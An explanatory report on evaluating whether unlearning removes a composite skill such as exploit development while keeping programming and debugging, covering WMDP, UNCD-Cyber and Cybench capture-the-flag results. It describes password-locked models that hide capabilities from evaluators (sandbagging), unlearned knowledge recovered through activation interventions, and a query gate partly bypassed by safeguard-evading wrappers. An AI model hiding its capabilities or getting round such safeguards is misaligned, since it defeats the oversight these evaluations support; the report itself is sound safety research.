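# Testing whether a composite skill has been removed from a language model while its component abilities remain

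## What does it mean to remove a skill but keep its parts?

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, so that its predictions become more accurate. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Through this process, the model gains abilities that nobody programmed by hand, such as translating, doing arithmetic, writing code and finding errors in code.

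A developer would rather not release some of those abilities. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. The word is a little misleading because it suggests deletion. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can find one training document among a model's parameters and delete it like a row in a database. The sure method is to train a new model without the document, but this is often too expensive for today's large models. Many unlearning methods therefore train the existing model to do badly on examples of the unwanted material while preserving its performance on everything else.

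Removing a skill from a model is quite different from removing a fact. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is a single statement, so an evaluator can ask for it in a dozen wordings and see whether the model still gives it. A model that can multiply will solve problems that appear in no training document, so losing any particular list of sentences would not amount to losing the skill. According to Bogen and colleagues, leaving out data works on discrete items but cannot target the general patterns a model has learned across many of them.

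A composite skill is the ability to complete a task that requires several simpler abilities, called component abilities, used together. Exploit development is an example. A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers never intended, and an exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of it. Developing an exploit requires programming, debugging (tracing why a program misbehaves) and often networking (knowledge of how machines exchange data). Each of these is useful on its own, so a company selling a coding assistant wants to keep all three, but it may want to remove the assistant's ability to develop exploits.

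Multiplication is a harmless example of a composite skill. Working out 23 × 14 on paper involves adding 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230 to get 322. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) tracked a model of under 100 million parameters through training and found that it mastered addition and subtraction first, then improved at multiplication, then at division. This order is consistent with multiplication depending on addition, but it would be much the same if multiplication were simply harder. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used these skills to test unlearning, with the goal of making a model forget multiplication and division while it keeps addition and subtraction.

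### The two-part claim

Somebody who says they have removed a composite skill and nothing else is making two claims. Write S(model, task, B) for the score a model reaches on a task when the evaluator may spend up to B on drawing the ability out. For a composite task C with components a₁, a₂ and so on, the claims are:

- S(changed model, C, B) ≤ S(reference model, C, B)
- S(changed model, aᵢ, B) ≥ S(original model, aᵢ, B) − mᵢ, for every component aᵢ

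The reference model was never trained on the target skill but is otherwise as similar as possible to the changed model. The margin mᵢ is the largest loss the developer will accept on component aᵢ, and it means little unless the developer sets it before running the test.

B is the elicitation budget: the attempts, reasoning length, tools, information and further training that the evaluator allows. The composite claim is definite only when B is specified. A model that can't multiply can still find 23 × 14 by adding up fourteen 23s if it has room to write out the working, but it fails if it is allowed only one short answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly classifies tasks by whether a model can solve them under a limit on computation. A task is out of reach when a correct answer has effectively zero probability, and reliably solvable when that probability exceeds a chosen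 threshold. Many tasks fall in between. If a model succeeds on average once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who makes one attempt will almost certainly record a failure, while one who makes a thousand has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). One success may be all that matters when success is obvious, as it often is with a working exploit.

An evaluator with a generous budget may end up teaching the skill instead of finding it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability when it gives good responses across representative inputs. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't itself supply what is under test, gets it to do so. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate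 a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (nudging the model's behaviour without retraining it) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

Both boundaries are sensible, but both leave awkward cases. Comparing the changed model with a reference model resolves most of them. If the dictionary accounts for all of the changed model's success, a reference model that never learned French will score just as well with it, and the evaluator will not mistake the dictionary's help for leftover skill. A skill therefore counts as removed if it is no easier to draw out of the changed model than out of the reference within the stated budget. If the skill is still in the model but doesn't show in ordinary use, the developer has suppressed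 it rather than removed it.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) provides evidence, from a rather artificial setting, that a model can have every component ability and still lack the composite skill. Its experiments attached small learned blocks of input to frozen language models, each block teaching one operation on digits or on a record. For example, one block shifts a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits in pairs, turning that result into 66747328. When the models had to apply two such operations in one run, their average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When the output of one run became the input of the next, it was between 88.2% and 100%. The result doesn't carry over directly to skills a model picks up in ordinary training, since the same blocks combined very well with operations learned in pretraining, with a median accuracy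 of 100% in a single run. But it does show that good scores on the components don't guarantee the composite skill, and that success can depend heavily on whether the model is allowed a second run.

### Four outcomes

Testing both halves gives four possible results.

| | Components kept | Components lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Composite lost** | The result the developer claims, if the failure holds up under the whole budget. If it holds only in ordinary use, this is suppression. | General damage. The model may fail at exploits because it can no longer program, or at products because it can no longer add. |
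| **Composite kept** | The change did not work, or the model rebuilt the skill from its parts. | The change hit the wrong target. A model might recite products it has memorised and get simple sums wrong. |

Real results rarely fit neatly into one cell. Lee and colleagues tried several unlearning methods on their arithmetic models. One, which trains the model towards uninformative answers on the unwanted problems, left accuracy at 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. Another, which pushes the model's internal activations on those problems in a random direction, left 6.8% and 62%. Both look successful on the forget test, where the changed model should do badly. But the activation method did worse on the retain test, where the model should do as well as before, and much of its damage fell on abilities it was supposed to spare. Even the better method counts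 as suppression, since the model quickly regained the lost operations with some further training.

The top right cell, where a model fails at both addition and multiplication, is ambiguous. The model may have lost the procedure for multiplying, or it may still know the procedure but get the sums inside it wrong. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which diagnoses failures in multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), distinguishes a model's natural capability, its score when it has to manage a task's prerequisites alone, from its intrinsic capability, its score when the evaluator supplies those prerequisites correctly. An evaluator can apply this distinction here by giving the damaged model each intermediate sum and checking whether it finishes the multiplication. If it does, the composite skill was only blocked, and anyone who repairs the model's addition also restores its multiplication.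 If exploit development were blocked in the same way, retraining the model's programming ability would restore it, and a later user is likely to do that retraining.

### Three models to compare against

The two inequalities compare the changed model's component abilities with those of the original model, before the change, and its composite skill with that of the reference model. (Lee and colleagues instead call the original the "reference model" and the one that never had the skill the "oracle".) When the models are small, one can build a reference model the way Lee and colleagues built their arithmetic oracle. They trained it for 1,000 steps, the same number as the original, on the same data, except that ordinary English text replaced the multiplication and division problems.

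An evaluator has to test this model rather than assume it would score zero, because a model can learn much of a withheld skill from its other training data. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on games in which no check ever occurs, then showed them positions where the king was in check. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the move actually played first in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for models with full training. They had learned most of how to choose a reply from the rest of chess, but not the rule that a check must be answered. A related model, which read games containing checks but got no training signal on the replies, put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. In strings describing molecules, a model trained without the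 signal for closing a ring gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.0004. A withheld skill may therefore be nearly intact or almost wholly missing, depending on how much of it the model can learn from the remaining data.

The hidden-skill control instead tests the evaluator's methods. When an evaluator tries hard to elicit a skill from a changed model and fails, either the skill is gone or the methods are too weak, and testing that model alone can't show which. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. The model performs at full strength with the password, so the evaluator knows the skill is there and can try to recover it without the password. Methods that miss a skill hidden this way can hardly certify that another model lacks one. Success is weaker evidence that the methods are adequate, because a password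 lock is only one way to hide a skill and possibly an easy one to break. Even so, these locks can be hard to break. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of evaluators five models, some of them locked like this, and the team judged only one correctly before it was allowed to use training.

### What should the target be?

So far we have used the reference model for measurement, but some researchers think matching it should be the goal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for one guarantee. Let D be the training data and F a precisely specified part of it, called the forget set. Exact unlearning turns a model trained on D into one whose parameters follow the same probability distribution as those of a model retrained from scratch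 on D without F. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by up to a stated tolerance, and may compare the models' behaviour instead of their parameters.

This definition matters for composite skills because it requires that the unlearned model be able to do anything the retrained model can do. Suppose a developer takes every exploit out of the training data, retrains, and finds that the new model still writes exploits because it is very good at programming and debugging. Under the strict definition, an unlearning method that stopped the original model from writing exploits would have removed too much. And if the exploits in F had made the original model a better debugger, true unlearning must remove that improvement too. Yoon and colleagues accept this, writing that a method that protects an ability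 which came from F may be very useful but solves a different problem.

Safety work generally defines what to remove by capability rather than by training data. Lee and colleagues use one set of examples to show what the model should lose and another to show what it should keep, and neither has to match any portion of the training data. The target is whatever the developer has decided is too dangerous, which makes it a policy. Yoon and colleagues object that policies are open to argument in a way that datasets are not. For example, it is unclear whether forgetting how to help with bomb-making covers only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. They describe WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, as a measure of suppressed capability rather than of unlearning in their sense.

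The objection about vagueness is fair, and it applies to exploit development too, since security staff write exploits to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix. But matching a retrained model seems to me the wrong goal for safety, and the two-part claim deliberately departs from it. The composite half allows the changed model to score below the retrained reference model. The component half compares the changed model with the original, because a customer who relied on the original's debugging does not care which documents taught it. The two halves can conflict, however, and the composite half can be true but useless. If the reference model itself writes working exploits, a changed model that does no better meets the standard but can be just as dangerous. A developer worried about harm therefore also needs an absolute limit on the composite score.

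Yoon and colleagues' most useful contribution for safety evaluators is their approach to testing. They propose held-out capability tasks, which are problems that reuse nothing from the forget set but require an ability it plausibly taught. Their example is a model trained without permission on another model's worked mathematics. If the model refuses to answer those particular problems, that is little evidence that the ability is gone, so the evaluator should set new and different ones and compare the score with the retrained model's. These tasks are separate from retain tests because they measure the ability that was supposed to be removed. In response to the objection that retraining a very large model is too expensive, they say a developer should use the best substitute available, such as a smaller retraining study or the last copy saved before the data was added, and state what it fails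 to capture.

### The recombination argument

Another objection applies whichever target one prefers. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may recombine harmless knowledge it has kept into the capability that unlearning took away. In one of their examples, a model reconstructs security exploits by combining basic programming concepts. They describe knowledge as typically localised (a particular fact or pattern), whereas capabilities come from many pieces of knowledge interacting, sometimes across different fields. An unlearning method can remove pieces that are dangerous in themselves, but if the danger lies in the combination and the developer wants to keep every piece, there may be nothing to remove.

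Barez and colleagues make this argument in a review of the field, and they do not report how often a model rebuilds a removed skill, how much help it needs, or whether exploit development is more exposed to the problem than chemistry. The arithmetic case shows that rebuilding is possible in principle, since multiplication is repeated addition. But it is about as favourable a case as one could pick, because addition supplies everything needed and the recipe fits in a sentence. Exploit development may depend on a good deal that programming does not supply, such as knowing which flaws are worth pursuing, and a model without that knowledge might search for a very long time. The chess results are mixed, since judgement about moves carried over but the rule about check did not.

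Even if the argument is right, a skill that a model can rebuild only with thousands of attempts and an expert's guidance is less of a worry than one it can rebuild from a single request. Barez and colleagues also warn that a model stripped of its understanding of security flaws may be unable to recognise and avoid similar flaws elsewhere. Spotting a dangerous bug is part of both attacking a program and writing a safe one, so a developer has to decide whether to include that ability among the components to keep.

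## What do multiple-choice tests show about a removed skill?

The easiest way to check whether a model has lost a composite skill is to ask it questions about the subject instead of having it do the task. For example, to check whether a model can still write exploits, an evaluator asks it what various attack tools are for and compares its scores before and after the change. This is a knowledge proxy, a test of facts related to a skill used in place of a test of the skill itself. Much current practice goes back to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which released a public set of such questions along with an unlearning method to test on them. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.

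### How WMDP works

The set has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, starting from an account of how a language model might help an attacker. For cybersecurity, they followed an attack through four stages: gathering information about a target, finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, launching it, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. They focused most on the second stage because it is often the hardest. Questions on that stage require reasoning about code, interpreting raw data and knowing what common security tools do, and a few involve very simple exploit writing. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000.

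Li and colleagues call WMDP a proxy for two reasons. First, publishing truly dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, so the question writers chose material close to the dangerous knowledge (its precursors, neighbours and components) and dropped anything that experts flagged as sensitive. Second, Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be harmless, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps an attack requires. WMDP therefore tests for some of the components but not for the composite skill.

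The benchmark also doesn't test all the components. Where a component has both innocent and harmful uses, the question writers favoured mainly offensive material, since they didn't want to encourage the removal of useful knowledge. That is sensible for a benchmark that people will use to decide what to delete. But it means an evaluator can learn more from a low score about the model's knowledge of offensive facts than about its programming and debugging abilities, from which it might rebuild exploit development.

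Multiple-choice tests are scored automatically. The evaluator gives the model a question with options A to D, without worked examples, and takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model never has to write a sentence. Li and colleagues used WMDP as the forget test and MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, as the retain test. Guessing yields 25% on average, so they aimed to bring a model's WMDP score down towards 25% while maintaining its MMLU score.

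Their own method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), is of the same type as the activation method that did so much damage to the arithmetic models. It trains the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

L = E‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α·E‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here h is the model's internal activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same activation in the original model, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants the developer sets. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a large meaningless vector, which later layers have trouble using. The second holds activations on ordinary text where they were. These are the scores before and after, in percent:

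| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The three older methods tested on Zephyr either left much of the WMDP score in place or severely reduced the MMLU score, so this method was a real advance. But it was less precise than it looks from the last column, because scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions fell steeply while the overall average barely moved.

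Before unlearning, even the best of these models answered only about half the cyber questions correctly, so the models' scores could fall only 19 to 27 percentage points before reaching the level expected from guessing.

### Reading a recent result

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) report one of the cleaner results on this test in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. Their method lowers Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU score falls only from 58.90% to 58.05%. By their measurements, RMU does worse on both, with 28.20% on WMDP-Cyber and 57.50% on MMLU.

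The method works without any training. Beforehand, the developer sorts the material to be forgotten into clusters and records the model's average internal activation for each. When a user sends a message, a separate small program compares it with the clusters. If nothing is similar enough, the original model answers as usual. If something is, the method changes the activation h at one layer to

h′ = (h − αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

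where v is the direction of the forgotten material, after subtracting whatever it shares with the material to be kept, and α sets the strength. The fraction at the end restores the activation to its original length, so the change is purely a rotation away from the unwanted subject.

A score of 26.47% on 1,987 questions is 526 right answers. Random guessing would get about 497 right on average, and at least 526 roughly one time in fifteen, so the score is hardly distinguishable from guessing. If the model can answer a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this estimate, k was about 24% before the change and 2% after. The estimate is crude because real models have partial knowledge, but it suggests that the method suppressed the answers to around a quarter of the questions, since the model couldn't answer the others to begin with.

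The result supports a fairly narrow claim. With the gate in place and questions worded as they are in WMDP, Zephyr-7B picks the right letter about as often as it would by guessing, and its average score on a general exam is nearly unchanged. This offers some reassurance to a developer who serves the model through a website and worries about people asking it such questions.

The method's score does not support a claim of removal, because the method leaves every parameter unchanged. Turani and colleagues state that the forgotten content is still there and that anyone who can delete the stored directions can recover the original model. They present the method as a complement to changing the weights, for developers who keep the model on their own servers. In this report's terms it is suppression, but it scores lower than RMU. The score measures how the system answers under one set of conditions,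 so it can't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that has been steered away from it.

The result also doesn't show that the model can't do the composite task. Turani and colleagues describe WMDP as targeting a capability, but they measured accuracy on knowledge questions. The difference could matter a great deal for a gated method, because WMDP questions name their subject openly, which makes them easy for the gate to catch. Someone developing an exploit spends much of the time on requests that look like ordinary debugging, and a gate that compares each message with a library of attack material might let many of those through. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, the gate caught 86% of the questions it was supposed to catch, and 74% once they were wrapped in text designed to get around safeguards. A WMDP score doesn't show what percentage of disguised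 programming requests the gate would catch.

The 0.85-point drop in MMLU also needs careful interpretation, because the two papers' scores for the unmodified Zephyr-7B differ by almost as much (58.1 and 58.90). The drop may still be real, since a before-and-after comparison within one set-up is more reliable than a comparison across two. But a half-point gap between two methods' MMLU scores is too small to mean much.

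### Guessing is the wrong target

Papers usually treat 25% as the ideal score on the forget test. For the two-part claim to hold, however, the changed model must do no better than a reference model that never learned the skill. That reference model would probably score above 25%, for at least two reasons.

One is that some of the questions are harmless. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, had people rate a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions and judged that 20 of them test nothing dangerous. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, which any student of computing learns early. A good unlearning method should leave those answers alone. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, started at 58% on the whole test. If it keeps that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guesses on the other 108, its expected score is

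(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 = 38.6 / 128 ≈ 0.30

They call this assumption conservative because the harmless questions tend to be basic, and the model may know nearly all of them. If it knows all 20, the expected score rises to 47/128, or about 37%, which is what the model scored after their method was applied. By this estimate, a well-targeted method should bring the score to between 30% and 37%, and one that lowers it to 25% has also removed knowledge it should have kept.

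The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which starts at 43.1% accuracy, gives a floor of about 27.8%, slightly above the 26.47% from gated redirection. The gap is within the noise, since the test score alone is uncertain by about a percentage point either way, and the 128 questions are a small sample rated by one team. But the calculation is still a reason not to rank methods by how close they get to 25%, because a lower score in this range may simply mean more damage to abilities that were meant to remain.

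The other reason is that test-takers can use shortcuts. Easley and Farquhar found an example in TOFU. TOFU's authors are fictional, so a model can't know anything about them unless it has read their made-up biographies. Yet Gemma 2 9B got more than 63% of the multiple-choice questions right without that training, because the wording gave the answers away. One question asks how a writer uses her Chilean background in her novels, and only one of the six options mentions Chilean heritage without adding that the statement is mistaken. Easley and Farquhar removed such questions before running their tests. Their audit doesn't show how common the problem is in WMDP, whose expert-written questions may be better, but this is easy to check by giving the test to a model that can't know the material, or by showing a model the options without the question.

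Shortcuts distort the forget test because a model that has lost the facts but still reads carefully will score above chance, and so seem to remember them. To lower its score to 25%, the developer has to damage its ability to compare options, which is useful for many other tasks.

Turani and colleagues provide direct evidence that a model doesn't score zero on material it has never seen. On a benchmark built from real news articles, a model retrained without the articles in question scored 33.1 on questions about their content, presumably because a model can work out or guess much of the news. Their steered model scored 0.7. It therefore doesn't behave much like a model that has forgotten the articles, even though the usual reading of a forget test would count its score as a great success. WMDP results need this kind of comparison but seldom include it.

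### When the letters and the skill come apart

Even with a well-chosen target, a multiple-choice score measures only knowledge. A model can score well without having the skill, or score poorly and still have it.

A model can lose the facts related to a skill and still carry out the procedure. Someone who has forgotten the term "partial product" can still multiply 23 by 14, and a programmer who can't name any attack frameworks may still work out why a program crashes on a certain input and what follows from that. Li and colleagues' case for low scores depends on the skill needing the facts. That seems plausible for parts of biology, where a person can't work out an unpublished measurement by reasoning. It is less plausible for software, where the model can often recover a missing fact by running the program and observing the result. An evaluator can find out whether the skill remains only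 by giving the model the task itself, as in capture-the-flag exercises.

The reverse case is less often noticed, and it is more damaging to WMDP as a test for removing only the composite skill. Suppose a method leaves a model unable to develop exploits but preserves every component ability, including its general knowledge of security. The learned blocks described earlier, which worked separately but failed in combination, show that a model can be in roughly this state. The model's WMDP-Cyber score might hardly change, because most of the questions test pieces of knowledge that it still has. A researcher who judged methods by their WMDP scores would reject this method in favor of ones that remove the components.

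A model's answer letters can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge or skill. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, where they ran eight unlearning methods on two models. These are some of their results for Llama-3-8B. Gradient ascent trains the model to assign a lower probability to the unwanted text, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler variant. The conversation score comes from MT-Bench, where the lowest possible score is 1.

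| Version of the model | Cyberattack questions (%) | MMLU (%) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.96 | 62.19 | 5.62 |
| NPO alone | 29.75 | 22.95 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for drifting from the original | 56.27 | 55.70 | 1.01 |
| Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on retained text | 16.81 | 59.84 | 3.97 |

The NPO model is broken, although its 29.75% would look like a near-perfect forget score on its own. The damage shows up in the retain test for this model, but not for the one in the next row, which still answers more than half the questions correctly on both exams even though it can't hold a conversation at all. An evaluator using only multiple choice would report that this second model had forgotten little of the target skill and kept most of its other abilities.

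The last row's score of 16.81% is odder. A model that had merely forgotten the answers would get about 25%, and with tens of thousands of questions, bad luck can't explain the gap. The model may have failed to give a usable letter on many questions, or settled on one letter that is seldom correct. It may also have learned to avoid the right answer, which would require it to retain some trace of what the right answer is. A score well below chance is a warning sign and shouldn't count as extra forgetting.

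Easley and Farquhar found the same disagreement by scoring free-text answers as well as multiple-choice letters. They measured the cross-entropy of the correct written answer, which rises as the model becomes less likely to produce that answer. On Gemma 2 9B, RMU cut multiple-choice accuracy by 24.0 points and their own method cut it by 21.2, so RMU appears to cause slightly more forgetting. The order reverses in free text, where cross-entropy rose by 1.7 under RMU and by 5.4 under their method. A third method, which directly raises the model's error on the unwanted text, lowered multiple-choice accuracy by only 1.1 points but raised cross-entropy by 35.5, so the model could still pick out correct answers that it had become almost incapable of writing.

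### Recovered answers can mislead too

Degenerate output can make knowledge seem to return as well as vanish. A small 2026 experiment, which its author posted on a web forum, tested this on unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions. Unlearning with RMU lowered the score to 28.0%, and an intervention on the model's internal activations then raised it to 53.9%. For a model unlearned with a variant of RMU, the score rose from 34.3% to 57.9%. By the usual standard of test accuracy, both models had recovered more than half of the lost knowledge.

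The author then had the models write out their answers to questions whose answer letters had changed, and read them. Only 40% of the RMU model's apparently recovered answers, and 47% of the variant's, came with reasoning that supported the chosen letter. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the choice, made no sense, or was irrelevant to it. An NPO version's score rose from 26.6% to 56.4%, but the model produced incoherent text whatever the input, so the higher score is hard to call recovery.

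The figures of 40% and 47% should be compared with the results for questions that these models answered correctly both before and after the intervention, where only 63% and 60% of the explanations held up. Much of the nonsense therefore comes from the unlearning, which had left the models worse at explaining anything. The recovery looks exaggerated, but much of it seems real. The samples were small and one person did the grading, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. It is still believable that multiple-choice tests exaggerate recovery, because a slight shift in probabilities can change which of four letters a model picks, and some of those changes will be correct by accident.

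### Breaking the score down by concept

A single percentage also doesn't show which parts of a subject a model has lost. Lang and colleagues built a benchmark, UNCD-Cyber, to test those parts separately. Its questions on cyberattacks, about 34,000 in total, are organised by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attack techniques into domains such as reconnaissance and privilege escalation. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and seven doctoral students in computer science checked them. The easier questions test a single technique, while the harder ones describe a scenario and involve 2.1 techniques on average.

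The analysis borrows from educational testing, where a teacher wants to know which topics a pupil has mastered as well as the total mark. Each saved copy of the model, before, during and after unlearning, counts as a student. A table Q records which concepts each question tests. One version of the analysis then predicts the chance that student s answers question e correctly as

ŷ = σ( f( (θₛ − βₑ) ⊙ Qₑ ) )

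where θₛ is the student's mastery of each concept, βₑ is the question's difficulty on each concept, and multiplying by Qₑ discards the concepts the question doesn't test. The function f increases with mastery, and σ turns the result into a probability. Fitting this to the recorded answers gives an estimate of θ for every concept.

Averaged over all the concepts, these estimates add little to plain accuracy, with which they correlate at 0.93. The estimates for individual concepts are more useful, because an average can be falsely reassuring if an attacker needs only a domain that survived. The gradient-ascent model that scored 16.81% overall still did well on "collection", the gathering of data from a machine after a break-in. An NPO model that scored 50.10% had kept nearly all of its knowledge of reconnaissance. Two other versions of Llama had overall scores within about a point of each other,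 but one had lost some of its knowledge in several domains, while the other had mostly lost a single domain.

UNCD-Cyber still tests knowledge as a proxy for skill. It divides the subject by stages of an attack rather than by component abilities such as debugging, and a model can pass its hardest scenarios by recognising a good answer among four. A developer can use it to find out which facts an unlearning method missed, but not whether a model could carry out the steps of an attack in order, where a mistake at any step may ruin the result.

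### Why evaluators keep using it

Multiple-choice tests are still useful despite these faults. They need no human judge or secure test environment, and only one pass through the model per question. Shared software fixes the prompts, so two laboratories can get nearly the same score for the same model, as they did for Zephyr-7B. The questions are safe to publish, whereas a realistic test of exploit development may reveal what it is testing for. Li and colleagues also argue that developers' private tests tend to follow a few specific routes to harm and leave others unexamined, while thousands of short questions can cover a whole field.

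Sensitivity is perhaps the best argument for multiple-choice tests. Much unlearning research uses models of around 7 billion parameters, which may fail a full exploit task even before unlearning, in which case the task can't show a loss. Such a model starts at around 43% on WMDP-Cyber, which has 1,987 questions, so a fall of five points is clearly larger than chance variation. The test also lets researchers compare dozens of settings in the time it would take to run one realistic exercise.

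Multiple choice is therefore useful mainly for rejecting claims. If a developer says that a model has lost its knowledge of cyberattacks but it still picks 45% of the right letters, much of the knowledge is still there, and no further test is needed to show it. A score near the floor only justifies harder testing, which can begin by having the model write out its answers to a few dozen of the same questions. This takes little work, and in the forum experiment it was enough to reveal that the NPO model was incoherent, even though its multiple-choice answers had suggested a strong recovery.

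## What do capture-the-flag and other agentic tasks show?

A good answer about exploits doesn't show that a model can write an exploit. To test that directly, an evaluator can give the model a computer and a flawed program, and hide a secret that the model can read only by exploiting the flaw. Security competitions use this setup in capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, where the secret is a string of characters called the flag and competitors prove success by submitting it. Giving such a task to a language model is an agentic evaluation, a test in which the model uses tools over many steps and the evaluator scores the outcome.

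### From task to flag

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level competitions, with software for running a model on them. One task, MOTP, is a small website whose login page requires a one-time password as well as a name and password. The model receives a one-line goal, the site's address on a private network and a copy of the site's source code. The copy contains only a dummy flag. The real one is on the separate machine that runs the site, so reading the files isn't enough. To get it, the model has to find a working name and password in the site's files, find a bug in the code that checks the one-time password, and use the two together.

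A language model produces only text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that turns its text into actions and keeps a record of them. Each step t has three parts:

- The model reads its memory mₜ and writes a response rₜ containing an action aₜ, usually a command for the computer.
- The scaffold runs aₜ, which takes the machine from state sₜ₋₁ to sₜ and produces an output oₜ.
- The scaffold adds rₜ and oₜ to the memory, giving mₜ₊₁.

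In Zhang and colleagues' main set-up, the memory holds the original instructions and the last three rounds of responses and outputs. Before each command, the model has to write notes, including a comment on the last output and a plan. The run ends when the model submits an answer or has taken 15 steps. The model scores 1 if it produced the exact flag and 0 otherwise.

Capturing the flag tests the whole skill because no single part is enough to get it. A model that can name the type of bug in MOTP, or even point to the faulty line, scores 0 unless it also writes a working attack and runs it. Guessing doesn't help, since the flag is a long string rather than one of four options. A new CTF task is also close to the held-out capability tasks that Yoon and colleagues recommend, since it requires the ability but needn't reuse any of the material the developer removed.

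Success on a capture-the-flag task is strong evidence of the skill, provided the model solved it in the intended way. Failure has more possible causes, because the model also has to write commands in the right format, read long outputs and keep track of what it has tried. Damage to any of these abilities can keep it from finding the flag.

### Missing parts and missing connections

Zhang and colleagues divided their tasks into subtasks so that they could measure partial progress in failed runs. In the MOTP task, the model answers five questions in order: which file contains the login details, which file contains the bug, which operator causes it, what type of input gets past the check, and what the flag is. It has up to five steps and one answer for each question. In one run, GPT-4o missed the question about which file contains the bug but got the other four right, including the flag.

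This gives three scores for every model: the share of flags it gets with no guidance, the share it gets when led through the subtasks, and the share of subtasks it solves. These are some of the 2024 results, in percent, with one attempt per task:

| Model | Flags, unguided | Flags, guided | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5 | 15.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 17.5 | 28.7 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.8 |
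| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |

Each task is worth 2.5 points in the flag columns, so most of the gaps there are only one or two tasks. o1-preview solved nearly half the subtasks but got only four flags, with or without guidance. Llama 3.1 405B solved far fewer subtasks, yet guidance raised its total from three flags to six, which suggests that it could carry out some attacks it couldn't plan.

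An evaluator could interpret an unlearned model's scores in the same way. If its unguided score fell but its guided score did not, the model would have lost the ability to work out the steps of a task on its own, and a user could restore the skill by supplying them. If it also lost the guided flags but still solved the other subtasks, it could presumably understand a flaw but not exploit it. If all three scores fell, the model would have lost some of the component abilities.

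However, these subtasks don't fully separate component abilities from the composite skill. Four of MOTP's five questions test whether the model notices something in the code, while the last tests both writing the attack and making it work. A model that fails only the last question may be unable to write that sort of code at all, in which case it lacks a component ability rather than the ability to combine them. The subtasks are also steps in an attack, not general abilities such as programming, so a good subtask score doesn't show that the model's component abilities survived.

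### Where the scores stand now

In 2024, no model working without guidance solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken 24 hours and 54 minutes. Scores have clearly risen since then, though the following figures come from different set-ups and don't form a precise trend. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% in September 2025. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached 100% on the 35 Cybench tasks that Anthropic could run. In a newsletter, Mikhail Doroshenko lists GPT-5.5 at 96.3% on OpenAI's own set of professional CTF tasks, with 12 attempts at each.

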